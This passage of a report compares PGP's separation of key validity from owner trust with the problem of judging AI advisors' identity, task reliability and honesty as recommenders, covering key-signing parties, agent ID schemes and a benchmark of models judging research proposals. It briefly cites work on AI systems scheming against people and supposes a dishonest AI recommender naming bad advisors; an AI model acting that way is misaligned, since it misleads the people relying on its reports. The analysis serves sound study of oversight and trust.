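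Trust signatures make the dependence visible, because David has to publish his opinion of Irene before Alice's program can use it. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope likewise note in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* that Bob's trust in Claire passes to Alice only on the assumption that he recommends Claire to her. Trust signatures also let Alice limit delegation in advance. By contrast, the complaint about X.509 in the anonymous message of 2000 was that a central authority can delegate its role as far as it likes, and anyone whose browser trusts the authority has to accept the result.

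By signing David's key at level 2, Alice agrees to accept any introducer he appoints, now or later. Beth and her colleagues would let her attach conditions to her trust in him, such as a maximum number of recommenders, a limit to certain domains, or a list of people she refuses to rely on. In OpenPGP, the level roughly corresponds to the maximum, and the regular expression to the domain limit. A trust signature has no field for the list, so Alice cannot use it to trust all of David's choices except Chloe.

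By 1996, Finney was less hopeful than when he proposed a signature that would vouch for a person's judgment. He saw three ways of finding a stranger's key. Users could accept transitive trust, with all the layers of judgment it requires. A single authority could sign hundreds of thousands of keys, which would make careful checking difficult. Or users could accept that signatures would validate only a few keys. He found all three troublesome and wrote that they made him "question the whole notion of key signatures".

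## How the distinction worked in practice

Finney based his doubts on how he expected people to behave. Researchers have since watched people use PGP and measured the network of signatures that users built. Few users worked with both ratings, and the model has lasted mainly in communities of software developers who can meet in person and check one another's keys.

### What users made of the two ratings

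Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, studied PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of ordinary software. Its key window showed a validity rating and a trust rating beside every key. They first worked through the program themselves, trying to think like beginners. They found that PGP calculated validity from the trust ratings, but that users might not learn this unless they read the manual very carefully. Both words also have everyday meanings, so Alice might mark Carol as trusted because they are close friends, without realising that PGP would then accept keys Carol had signed.

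They then gave twelve people 90 minutes to use the program. All were experienced with email, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send a signed and encrypted secret itinerary to five colleagues. Only four managed it. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and seven encrypted messages with their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read them.

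Eight of the twelve participants fetched their colleagues' keys from a key server. Only three of the eight worried about whether to trust the keys, and none of those three used the validity and trust labels. One became very distressed and got no further in her last ten minutes. Another noticed that the campaign manager's key had signed all the others, and took this as evidence that they were genuine.

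He was reasoning about introducers, as PGP's designers had hoped users would. But the manager's key came from the same server as the other four, so an attacker could have made all five.

The test is better evidence that beginners overlook the ratings than that they misunderstand them. Whitten and Tygar did not ask participants to rate an introducer or sign another person's key, and most were stuck on more basic tasks. The trap they described is a plausible prediction by two experts.

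They suggested hiding both ratings from beginners, who they thought would worry about eavesdroppers rather than false keys. More experienced users could choose to display the ratings, but PGP would no longer calculate validity from them. This would prevent Alice's mistake with Carol, but it would also make owner trust mostly useless, because Alice would have to look through the signatures on each key and weigh them herself. Sheng and colleagues (2006) ran a pilot test of a later version and found that users still needed more prominent cues to validate a key.

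People who have read about the distinction can also find it confusing. In *How to setup trust?*, Cerqueira (2025) asked the GnuPG users' mailing list whether the word "unknown" beside each address on Werner Koch's key showed trust or something else, "like PGP's concept of validity". Cerqueira had signed the key locally and set its owner trust to marginal, but the word had not changed.

Bohm (2025) replied the next day that "trust" *is* PGP's concept of validity. He then described a separate database of "ownertrusts", but left someone else to explain what the listing showed.

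The word in the listing shows the validity of each binding, which Koch's own trust rating does not affect. Cerqueira's signature would normally have made the key fully valid. But it was a level 1 certification, which declares that the signer did no checking, and GnuPG ignores those by default. Someone who wanted to express a modest amount of trust could easily pick the lowest number on the menu.

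Published guides do not always use the two terms consistently. *PGP Web of Trust*, an introduction on the website Linux.com, first defines trust as certainty that a public key belongs to Alice. Further down, it calls this certainty "validity" and uses "trust" for how well someone verifies other people's identities. A later caption describes one character as having "full trust", although the screen above it shows full validity and unknown trust.

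Requests for help cannot show how common the mistake is, because people who understand a program seldom ask about it. But the mistake has persisted for a long time. In 2008, David Shaw, a GnuPG developer, told another user on the same list that his question confused validity with trust. The user was dismayed to learn that he would have to rate every introducer by hand.

### How carefully introducers checked

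Even a user who understands both ratings depends on introducers being careful, and introducers made many of their signatures at key-signing parties. Some of the largest parties took place at DebConf, the annual conference of Debian, a Linux distribution developed by volunteers around the world.

The Debian developer Gunnar Wolf described the 2005 party in Finland in *What defines an identity?* (2014). More than 200 people formed a folded ring and moved past one another, each holding a passport or identity card and a printed list of fingerprints. Getting through 200 people in two hours leaves 36 seconds for each. By the end, according to Wolf, nobody was checking anything, and everyone trusted the others to speak up if something looked wrong. A key could therefore collect many signatures from people who had all relied on someone else to check.

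The next year's party took place in Oaxtepec, Mexico, on 19 May 2006. Martin Krafft, a Debian developer, first showed a German identity card, then switched to one from the Transnational Republic, an organisation that issues identity cards but is not a state. Wolf recalls that "many tens of people" agreed to sign his key. Eventually a more diligent colleague loudly denounced the experiment.

Krafft reported that only one person in ten had said they would not sign. Javier Fernández-Sanguino Peña disputed this figure in the mailing-list thread *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (2006). He had noted which keys he would not sign, without telling their owners, and wanted Krafft to count the signatures he received. Another participant had done the same with people who showed odd documents, such as a university cafeteria card. Krafft's figure could therefore leave out many silent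 refusals, and "many tens" is the number of people who agreed to sign, not the number of signatures.

The developers also argued about the card itself. Junichi Uekawa wrote that most developers could not know which documents other countries considered official, so signing depended on goodwill. Someone replied by asking whether Uekawa had really thought there was a country called the Transnational Republic. Krafft maintained that nobody could simply buy the card, because the issuer checked an official document first.

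Nobody at the party certified a false binding, because the key did belong to Krafft. Wolf had known him for three years and did not need a card to recognise him. People who signed because they knew him had good evidence, but the experiment could not separate them from people who relied on the card and might have signed for an impostor carrying a similar one. A stronger test would have used a stranger with a false name and counted the signatures that later appeared on the key.

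The call to revoke signatures on Krafft's key was a strange remedy, because those signatures were correct. The experiment instead cast doubt on owner trust in anyone who had accepted the card. One developer wrote that he would probably not trust keys signed by people who thought such a document was valid. Similarly, someone who thought Krafft had acted in bad faith had reason to discount his certifications of other people, but not to doubt his name.

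Debian used the old format more carefully for a couple of years, then changed it to encourage people to talk to one another. Wolf now signs keys only for people he knows well enough to recognise, including those who live under a pseudonym, and he does not rely on government documents. In its guidance, Debian still tells developers never to sign a key for somebody they haven't met in person.

In 2009, Krafft suggested requiring everyone whose key was to appear in a Debian keyring to commit to a signing policy, and he helped with the key signing in 2013. By 2025, the key signing party lasted all of DebConf. In *get your personalized map of debconf25 in brest*, Wolf (2025) offered each participant a map of their place in the network of signatures, to help them decide whom to approach.

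### How far the network reached

An introducer can help Alice only if a chain of signatures connects her key to the one she wants. Ulrich and Holz looked for such chains in a complete copy of the key server database from December 2009.

| Keys | Number |
|---|---|
| All keys in the database | 2,725,504 |
| Keys still in use that had signed another key or carried another key's signature | 325,410 |
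| Keys in the largest group whose members could all reach one another | 44,952 |

Most published keys were outside the network. The owners of the 45,000 keys in the largest group, under 2 percent of the total, could make full use of the network. They could also reach about 92,000 keys outside the group, but the owners of those keys could not find a chain of signatures back to the group.

Belonging to the group was not always enough to reach another member's key, because of GnuPG's five-step limit. Three-quarters of the 45,000 keys could reach 30,500 others or fewer within this limit, so for most members about a third of the group or more was too far away. Ulrich and Holz concluded that about 40,000 keys were reachable, but that is the figure for the best-connected key they found.

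Most keys in the group also had signatures from only one or two other members, so they could rarely meet GnuPG's usual requirement of three marginally trusted introducers. A correspondent would generally need to trust one of the signers fully to accept such a key through an introducer.

Even these numbers are upper limits. Owner trust is private, so Ulrich and Holz could see that a chain existed but not whether anyone had rated the people in it. Sequoia-PGP's documentation describes the published signatures, before a user has chosen any introducers, as "a soup of partially entangled certificates." Ulrich and Holz also could not count keys that their owners had never published.

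But the network was hard to break up, and it seemed to follow real social connections. Its largest group shrank to half its size only after about 14,000 randomly chosen keys were removed. One method divided this group into about 1,400 smaller communities, and in 40 percent of them the signatures dated from within 30 days of one another, as they would after a key-signing party. Many of the paths may run through signatures made at these parties, so the quality of checking there matters more.

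Ulrich and Holz advised newcomers to get a signature from someone in the largest group, or from one of the few certifying authorities in it. The authority run by the German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the largest group, perhaps because the other keys' owners had stopped at one signature and never signed anyone else's key.

Trust signatures could have spared users much of the work of rating introducers, but few people adopted them. Shaw wrote in 2008 that they were "not really used very much outside of corporate (very hierarchical) environments". He gave no count, but as one of GnuPG's developers he was well placed to know. One department in a company can appoint introducers for everyone, whereas among friends someone has to publish an opinion of someone else's judgment.

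Encrypted email in general stayed rare. In *Securing Email*, Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) described PGP as "plagued by lack of adoption and severe usability issues surrounding key management". They found that companies and governments with strong reasons to protect their mail had adopted a rival standard, S/MIME, and that messaging apps had brought encryption to over a billion people. These apps usually fetch keys from the provider's server, so most users never have to choose an introducer.

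### The flooding of keys in 2019

In June 2019, unknown attackers attached tens of thousands of bogus certifications to the published keys of Daniel Kahn Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, two well-known members of the OpenPGP community. The attack was easy because the main network of key servers let anyone add certifications to anyone else's key and never deleted any. When a user downloaded a fresh copy of either key, GnuPG could become very slow or stop working.

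The bogus certifications did not make any false key valid, because nobody had rated the invented signers. But PGP's trust ratings do not limit how much material users can receive from strangers. GnuPG had to read and store the signatures before it could ignore them, and that was enough to cause the damage.

The developers responded with GnuPG 2.2.17, released in July 2019, which by default discards other people's certifications when it downloads a key from a key server. A new key server, keys.openpgp.org, had opened in June. It normally gives out keys without these certifications, and it publishes an email address only after someone with access to that address has confirmed it.

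This protected users but cut off many of the certifications that introducers depend on. If David certifies Blake's key and uploads the result, Alice's copy of GnuPG will now discard his certification. She can still rate David as highly as she likes, but her rating will not help validate Blake's key unless the certification reaches her some other way, such as in a file from Blake.

Programs also began to rely on other evidence. With a Web Key Directory, Alice's program fetches Blake's key from a website controlled by his email provider, so she relies on the provider rather than on anyone she has rated. With trust on first use, the program accepts the first key it sees for an address and warns her if a different one turns up later. This protects her from a later substitution but not from a false first key.

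Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* recommends combining trust on first use with PGP's older model, because "very few people understand how the Web of Trust works". Both newer methods help a program decide whose key it has, but not whether that person is a careful introducer.

### Where introducers remain in use

In December 2025, a participant in a mailing-list discussion of flaws in GnuPG asked whether anything still used the "cobweb of trust". Someone suggested Debian's keyring, and Funk (2025) added the Linux kernel in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*. OpenPGP is still under active development, but the work no longer centres on introducers. Highlights of the March 2026 OpenPGP Email Summit included encryption that can withstand quantum computers, signing email by default and reliable deletion.

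Arch Linux, another distribution, makes unusually direct use of marginal trust. Several developers each hold one of its main keys, and its package manager trusts each of these keys marginally. Users' computers accept a packager's packages only if at least three of the holders have signed the packager's key, so one careless or dishonest holder cannot admit a new packager alone.

However, Arch's package manager also treats a valid key as one that may sign packages. A signature from a main key therefore serves as a permission as well as a statement about a name. This works because the holders of the main keys sign only for approved packagers. If a holder used a main key to certify a friend who had nothing to do with Arch, the certification would be true, but it would still count towards letting that friend release software.

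Debian separates the two questions more clearly. Applicants need existing developers to certify their keys. Signatures on a key do not show that its owner can maintain a package, so the project also reviews applicants' skills and their understanding of its rules.

The Linux kernel project requires two other kernel developers to sign a newcomer's key, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. Ryabitsev maintains these keys in a repository that replaces the old key servers. The project judges code separately. Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* reports that when the developer Kees Cook sent Linus Torvalds some security patches, Torvalds replied that they looked fine. He refused them because Cook had not used his usual key, which left too little evidence of who had sent them.

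These projects have mostly replaced private owner trust with a shared rule. Someone who installs Arch or Debian doesn't rate the developers one by one, because the project has already decided whose signatures count. This removes the task that ordinary users found hardest, but brings back part of the central authority that Zimmermann wanted to avoid.

Sequoia-PGP still leaves the choice with individuals, but its command-line program, `sq`, requires them to specify which judgment they are making. The command `sq pki vouch add` certifies that a key belongs to someone, while `sq pki vouch authorize` makes the key's owner an introducer and can limit that role to particular domains. Two similar commands under `sq pki link` record the same decisions privately. A user in Cerqueira's position would at least not have to work out which of two things "trust" meant.

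### Proposed replacements

The xz backdoor prompted the Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, to look for something better than PGP key signing. One of its projects, LF Decentralized Trust, objects that the current system makes developers' relationships public and takes too much manual work to extend to thousands of other projects. In February 2026, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman helped present a plan to replace the "legacy GPG web-of-trust" with credentials in a digital wallet.

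The plan has two main kinds of credential. Two people who know each other can exchange relationship credentials through a private channel. A community, such as the kernel project, can issue membership credentials. If it gives each person only one, these can also prove that the holder is a real and unique human. A zero-knowledge proof would let developers prove this without revealing who they are.

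In the abstract for *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a talk scheduled for 7 October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised a working demonstration ready for kernel.org to adopt. LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have a version for maintainers to review in Prague the next day.

The credentials distinguish between knowing someone, belonging to a community and being a unique person. But their proponents tend to conflate identity with judgment. Reed and colleagues, for example, ask how a project can be confident that a contributor is not a malicious adversary, and offer proof of personhood as part of the answer, although an adversary can be a real person with only one credential.

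Jia Tan's attack on xz is a good test case. A system that allowed one credential per person would have made it harder to invent the people who pressed Lasse Collin to hand over xz, if he had asked complainers to prove that they were real. It would have done less to stop Jia Tan, who might have been a real employee of a hostile organisation. Affinidi, a software company helping to build the new system, points out that the attacker had spent nearly three years earning a good reputation. Collin could honestly have issued Jia Tan a relationship credential, and the xz project could have issued a membership credential.

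Membership credentials also raise the problem of recommendation. LF Decentralized Trust wants kernel developers to be able to show their credentials to other projects as evidence of standing. A credential can prove that the kernel community issued it, but the other project still has to judge how carefully that community admits members, much as Alice has to form an opinion of David.

In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto introduced Vouch, a tool for open source projects. AI had made code so easy to produce that these projects were receiving a flood of worthless contributions. Willison (2026) reports in *Vouch* that someone can contribute to a project that uses the tool only after a trusted person has vouched for them. Projects can also "denounce" people to block them, a negative statement that has no equivalent in PGP.

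Vouch keeps a list of the people a project will let in, but does not establish who they are. A project hosted on GitHub, for example, relies on GitHub accounts for that. This separates identity from judgment, but each project still decides what vouching means and who may do it. A project that lets everyone on the list vouch for others assumes that good programmers can also judge other programmers well.

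Rudra (2026) reports in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* that projects can also combine their lists, so that one can check whether another already trusts a newcomer. A small project could save a lot of work by accepting a larger one's list. But the larger project may have vouched for someone who had only corrected one spelling mistake, and its list might not show this.

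## Separating an AI advisor's identity from its reliability

Someone who takes advice from an AI system has much the same problem as a project that borrows another project's list of trusted people. If the system recommends another advisor, the recommendation may be based on careful testing or on almost nothing, and the name alone doesn't show which. Someone applying PGP's distinction would ask separately which system is answering and how far to rely on its opinion of other advisors.

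### Deferring to a mentor

AI systems can take advice as well as give it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised learning agent that sometimes lets a mentor decide for it. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95 percent. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

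This caution discourages the agent from trying anything new, so at each step it considers asking the mentor:

1. It draws one model of the mentor and one model of the world at random, in proportion to their probabilities.
2. It calculates how well it would do in that world by acting as that mentor would.
3. It compares the result with the worst-case value of its own plan plus a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is higher, the mentor chooses the next action.

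Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event, even one its designers could not have described. This safety guarantee doesn't cover the mentor, who may cause such an event by mistake while acting for the agent. A poor mentor also lowers the standard the agent is sure to reach.

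The proofs assume very little about the mentor, who "could be a human or a known-safe policy", and they don't cover how to choose one. The agent learns about the mentor only when it asks, and it asks less and less often, so it could take a long time to detect that someone had replaced the mentor.

An AI system that people already trust might take over the mentor's role and name further advisors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers a larger step, in which AI systems do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors. It treats as separate requirements that the systems are not scheming against people, that they are aligned, and that they are competent at the tasks people hand over. It also considers the case where no AI could be relied on to make further deference go well, so people could defer to AI systems only on other tasks. Building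 a successor is different from naming an existing advisor, but in both cases an AI system helps decide what people will rely on next.

Neither work compares mentors with PGP introducers. That comparison, the three judgments that follow and the worked record at the end are this report's own argument, based on these sources.

### Three judgments about an advisor

Suppose Alice uses an AI system, A, for questions about income tax. She has three separate things to judge.

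| Judgment | Question | Counterpart in PGP |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which system is answering? | Validity |
| Task reliability | How well does it answer tax questions? | None |
| Recommending | How competently and honestly does it choose other advisors? | Owner trust, in part |

PGP has no counterpart to task reliability. It can confirm who signed something, as it could for the backdoored releases of xz, but not whether the contents are good.

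Owner trust only partly matches the judgment of whether to rely on an advisor's recommendations. If A tells Alice to ask another system, B, it makes claims about which system B is and how good it is. Someone who issues a trust signature also makes both claims, but the second covers only the key owner's care in checking keys, not their knowledge of tax. PGP therefore offers a way to record and limit recommendations, but it has not been used to vouch for expertise in general.

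An advisor can do well on one judgment and badly on another. A comparison service might be unable to work out a tax bill but keep accurate test results for systems that can. The reverse is also possible. Cohen and Hutter discuss designs in which a mentor watches an agent and intervenes when it sees danger. They warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it would never take those actions itself.

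Skill at a task and reliability as a recommender may be more closely linked for advisors than for PGP users. If A knows tax law and can answer the same questions as B, it can find the mistakes in B's answers, which should make it a better recommender. But Alice is most likely to want another advisor when A can't help her, for example because she has started earning money abroad. A's knowledge of domestic tax then helps it much less in checking B's work. Even when A can check B's work, Alice still has to consider whether it will report its findings honestly.

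### What counts as the same advisor

A person who advises Alice remains the same person next week, but an AI advisor has several parts that can change independently:

- The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it turns text into an answer.
- The version is the label its developer gives to a particular release.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.
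- The tools are whatever else the system can use, such as a search engine or a calculator.
- The operator is the company or person running the service.

Which parts matter depends on why Alice wants to identify the advisor. If she wants compensation for bad advice, she mainly needs to know the operator. If she wants to know whether last month's good answers are evidence about today's, she needs to know whether anything that affects the answers has changed.

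*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, roughly one user's chat session, an ID with one part for the system and another for the instance. The ID can also contain or link to attributes such as the system prompt, test results and records of past incidents.

Suppose A's operator replaces the model without announcing it. Alice still finds the same name, web address and design. Chan and colleagues would require a new system identifier, because they treat ChatGPT running on GPT-4 as a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. But Alice depends on the operator to issue the new identifier and update the attributes. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document describing the model's properties and tests.

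A shared PGP key can cause a similar problem. If a company's helpdesk has one key, its binding to the helpdesk's address may remain correct after a careless employee replaces a careful one. Alice's program will still treat the key as valid and apply her old rating.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. If another company obtains A's weights and fine-tunes them on its own sales material, the copy may keep much of A's knowledge but give different advice. Chan and colleagues would give the copy a new system identifier with a link to the original. Alice could see from the link where the copy came from, but she cannot assume that it is as reliable as A.

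A fingerprint of the weights would not be enough to establish an AI advisor's identity. It would change if someone altered a single weight, even if the answers stayed practically the same. Alice also couldn't compute it for a model running on someone else's servers.

Suppose two travel companies use the same model. In its system prompt, one company tells the model to recommend the best hotel for the customer, while the other tells it to recommend hotels that pay the company a commission. Both assistants might explain visa rules equally well, so evidence about how one performs that task could apply to the other, but evidence about its hotel recommendations would not. Chan and colleagues list the system prompt among the attributes an ID could include, but note that prompts can contain private information, so an operator might reveal only part of one.

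These cases suggest that Alice should attach each rating to the whole configuration she used, as far as she can determine it, rather than to the model or product name.

### Why old ratings expire

A rating can become inaccurate while the name stays correct. Suppose Alice has checked 200 of A's answers and found 190 right, or 95 percent. The operator then swaps the model for one that gets 80 percent right. After Alice checks another 100 answers and finds 80 right, her running average is 270 out of 300, or 90 percent. She now overestimates the advisor's accuracy by 10 percentage points, because two thirds of her evidence comes from the old model.

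She may not notice quickly. An advisor that is right 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of answering ten checked questions in a row correctly. If she checks one answer in ten, she will have asked about a hundred questions by the tenth check.

The average can also hide changes in particular subjects. An update might improve answers about pensions and worsen those about inheritance, leaving the overall score at 95 percent. That score would still be correct, but it would be misleading for a question about inheritance.

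Treating every update as a new advisor would be wasteful, since many updates are small and the operator may test them well. Chan and colleagues suggest that IDs could link to incidents for one version or for all versions of a system. Alice could likewise keep a separate score for each version and give older scores less weight. How much less depends on what changed, which she usually has to learn from the operator.

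The operator's record therefore matters more than the advisor's name suggests. When an operator replaces a model without telling anyone, it chooses its users' next advisor for them. A meta-introducer does something similar when it appoints a new introducer, except that here Alice may never learn of the change. If the operator's past updates kept the advice good, she has some reason to expect that the next one will too. That evidence is about the operator's judgment in choosing models, so it may remain more useful after a change of model than evidence about the old model's answers.

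### How current schemes handle identity and trust

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by booking travel or calling another company's software. Several proposals for identifying agents separate identity from trust, but they differ in what they identify.

According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an identifier might do no more than name a particular agent or show that some agent took part. The paper calls any further information attached to the identifier an "agent card". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests including certifications and warns that someone could steal an ID. *AICID* (2026) proposes persistent identifiers for AI contributors to research papers. Its minimum record lists the agent's name and type, the base model and version, the human operator and the associated works, but has no field for a rating. Anyone who kept ratings under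 these identifiers would also have to record the version.

Chan and colleagues set out four conditions that Alice must meet before she can trust the information in an ID:

1. She received the same ID that its author created.
2. The person or company named as its author really created it.
3. It belongs to the instance she is dealing with.
4. She trusts its author.

Digital signatures and related methods can help with conditions 1 to 3. Chan and colleagues mostly do not address condition 4 or the accuracy of the information. Even an honest author can make a mistake, so an advisor's ID can pass every technical check and still describe a model the advisor no longer uses.

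A similar distinction applies to signed web requests. *HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), a draft published through the IETF, describes how an agent can send or point to the key that verifies its requests to a website. It separates "Which key signed this" from the question of why anyone should trust that key. An agent can, for example, send only the bare key, which acts as a pseudonym. The website can then build up a reputation for the key without knowing who holds it, much as readers did with the novelist Nightjar.

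Another option links the key to a web address. If a website has no list of expected signers, Hardt and Meunier forbid it to treat a correctly formatted address as evidence that the address's owner authorised the request. Even a key that certainly belongs to A's operator doesn't identify the model. The signature doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the operator can replace them and keep signing with the same key.

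A second IETF draft, *OAuth Identity Assertion Trust Framework* (McGuinness, 2026), covers accepting someone's word for a particular purpose. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one online service act for a user on another. In the draft's example, an AI agent platform tells another company's tool that it is acting for a user at example.com. The tool must make two checks, and passing one does not count as passing the other. It must check that it recognises the platform as a signer, and that the owner of example.com has authorised the platform to make statements about that domain's users.

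This is close to the difference between recognising A and accepting what A says about B. However, the authority in McGuinness's draft is permission to speak for a domain's users, not skill in choosing agents. The draft also limits delegation to one step, so the owner of example.com must list every authorised platform directly, and a listed platform cannot authorise others. This makes permission quicker to withdraw and prevents an attacker who breaks into one platform from authorising more.

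ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, comes closest to rating advisors. A blockchain is a shared public record that no single company controls. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three separate registries. The identity registry points to a description of an agent, the reputation registry handles feedback from its clients, and the validation registry records independent checks of its work. The identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), but the developers withdrew the validation registry for rework.

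These registries keep identity and task reliability apart, but an agent's reliability can change while its identity stays the same. The identity is a token that its owner can sell, and Singh warns that the agent's reputation goes with it. A buyer could therefore put a worse model behind a well-rated identity. Singh also notes that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so that earlier feedback no longer describes it. A later text of the standard on Ethereum's site acknowledges that the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

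False reviews are another weakness, because anyone can create many accounts and praise their own agent. Alice can protect herself by counting only reviews from clients she knows, much as PGP ignores certifications from people she hasn't rated. The Ethereum standard leaves it to other services to give reputations to the reviewers themselves. Those reputations would be the nearest equivalent to owner trust in any of the schemes, since they would rate someone's opinions of other agents.

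| Scheme | What it identifies | What it records about reliability | Rating as a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs proposed by Chan and colleagues | A system and one instance of it | Tests, incidents and certifications | None |
| Signed keys in Hardt and Meunier's draft | Whoever holds a key | Nothing, though websites can keep their own scores | None |
| Issuer checks in McGuinness's draft | The signer of a statement about a user | Whether the domain's owner authorised the signer | None |
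| Registries proposed by De Rossi and colleagues | An entry that an owner can transfer | Clients' feedback and validators' checks | None, though outside services may rate reviewers |

None of the four defines a rating for how well an agent recommends other agents. ERC-8004 lets developers choose their own tags, so a client could label feedback "good recommendations". But other programs would have no agreed way to interpret that label, and the agent's average score might still combine feedback on its recommendations with feedback on its other work.

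### A record for one advisor

Alice could keep the missing rating herself. Suppose A's operator plans to close the service, and A recommends B as a replacement. B then recommends a third system, C, for a question about foreign earnings. Alice has kept the following record for A (the details are invented).

| Field | Alice's entry for A |
|---|---|
| Operator and address | The company she pays, at its usual web address |
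| Model and version | Version 4.1, according to the operator |
| System prompt and tools | Prompt unknown; can search the tax authority's website |
| Task reliability | 57 of 60 checked answers on income tax were right |
| Recommending | Named six tax advisors, of which five answered well |
| Choosing recommenders | No evidence |
| Subject limit | Income tax |
| Depth limit | 2 |
| Review | When the version changes, or after six months |

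The depth limit works like the level of a trust signature. A limit of 2 lets Alice consider B and C, but not a fourth system that C recommends. A limit of 1 would have allowed only B.

The subject limit applies to every step. If Alice trusts B's recommendations only on tax, and B recommends C for both foreign earnings and pension investing, she can use the recommendation only for foreign earnings. In PGP, a program can enforce this kind of limit by comparing an email address with a pattern. The boundaries between subjects are less clear. A question about moving a pension abroad might concern both tax and investment, and Alice may know too little to decide whether it falls within the limit. If she asks C, C is helping to set the limits of its own authority.

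Before following the recommendation, she also has to know she has reached the right system. B should give her C's operator, address and version, since a name alone could lead her to an imitation. A signed key could confirm that she has reached the operator B meant, but she would still have to find out whether the operator had changed the model since B last tested it.

If those details match, Alice can conclude that C is worth trying for questions about tax on foreign earnings, but not that its answers are right 95 percent of the time, because that figure describes A's answers. She also can't apply A's record of five good recommendations out of six to B, which has no record of choosing advisors.

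A rough calculation shows how much depends on B. Suppose half of all available advisors are good enough for Alice. She guesses that B has an 80 percent chance of being a competent and honest recommender, and that 80 percent of such a recommender's choices would be good. If B is merely incompetent, its choice is no better than a random one. The chance that C is good enough is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

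or 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for an advisor picked at random. If B's failure would instead take the form of dishonesty, and a dishonest B would always name a bad advisor, the chance falls to 64 percent. Alice's evidence about A doesn't tell her which kind of failure is more likely.

The first figure in the calculation is the hardest to justify. A may have recommended B because B answers tax questions well, without checking how B chooses other advisors. Alice set A's depth limit at 2 although the field for choosing recommenders was empty. A limit of 1 would have matched her evidence, and McGuinness's rule against further delegation would also have led her to choose 1. She could still try C as a system she had heard of, but she would have no reason to accept it on A's word.

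A's record also doesn't show whether A tested the current version of B, whether A's operator gains anything when Alice chooses B, or whether advice that passed A's test would be good enough for her. If A is updated before it closes, the old version's recommendation of B remains as good as the evidence behind it, but any new recommendation comes from a system whose judgment Alice hasn't tested.

Alice should therefore start a separate record for C and leave its task reliability blank. She can ask C some of the 60 questions she has already checked, which is quicker than waiting to see how its new advice turns out. Good answers would be direct evidence about C, independent of A and B. But they would cover only income tax questions she already understands, and she needs C's advice on a question she doesn't understand.

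## Whether AI systems can recommend other AI systems

Alice's record for A has only six recommendations, five of them good. If half the advisors A could have named were good, A would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time by choosing at random. Six results are too few to rate a recommender, so Alice might look for evidence about how well AI systems judge one another in general. Most published tests measure skills that a recommender would need, such as telling good work from bad. Few measure how well a system's choice of another system turned out.

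### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. They did the work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and through its fellowship programme. Nobody can quickly check whether a proposal is a good one, so they used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. They built the test in four steps:

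1. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote proposals in response to a set of research questions.
2. Researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four of them working separately on each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, and only where the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

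The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at other work, did about as well as guessing at random.

With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Fable 5's score may therefore reflect guessing, especially since the top score among many models is usually partly due to luck. The gap between 60 and 77 percent is harder to explain by chance.

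However, the 77 percent overstates how well the researchers do, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised this to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues compared each preference with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so the increase isn't only a result of people agreeing with those they had talked to. Discussion sometimes helped because one researcher had misread the proposal.

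A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might have improved both scores. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. *TastyBench* instead tests whether models can predict which papers will gain citations fastest. Citation rates don't depend on a panel's opinion, although a paper can attract citations without being good.

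If the TASTE scores carried over to choosing advisors, Fable 5 would recommend them only slightly better than chance. Suppose it chooses among four advisors by comparing them in two pairs and then comparing the winners. With 60 percent accuracy per comparison, it would choose the best advisor 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Random choice would find the best advisor 25 percent of the time, and a researcher who judged 77 percent of pairs correctly would find it 59 percent of the time.

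Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69 percent. When both answered the same question, models' judgments seemed to depend too much on how closely each proposal followed the question. Alice's choice between two advisors for one tax question is more like this harder case.

### Whether good workers make good judges

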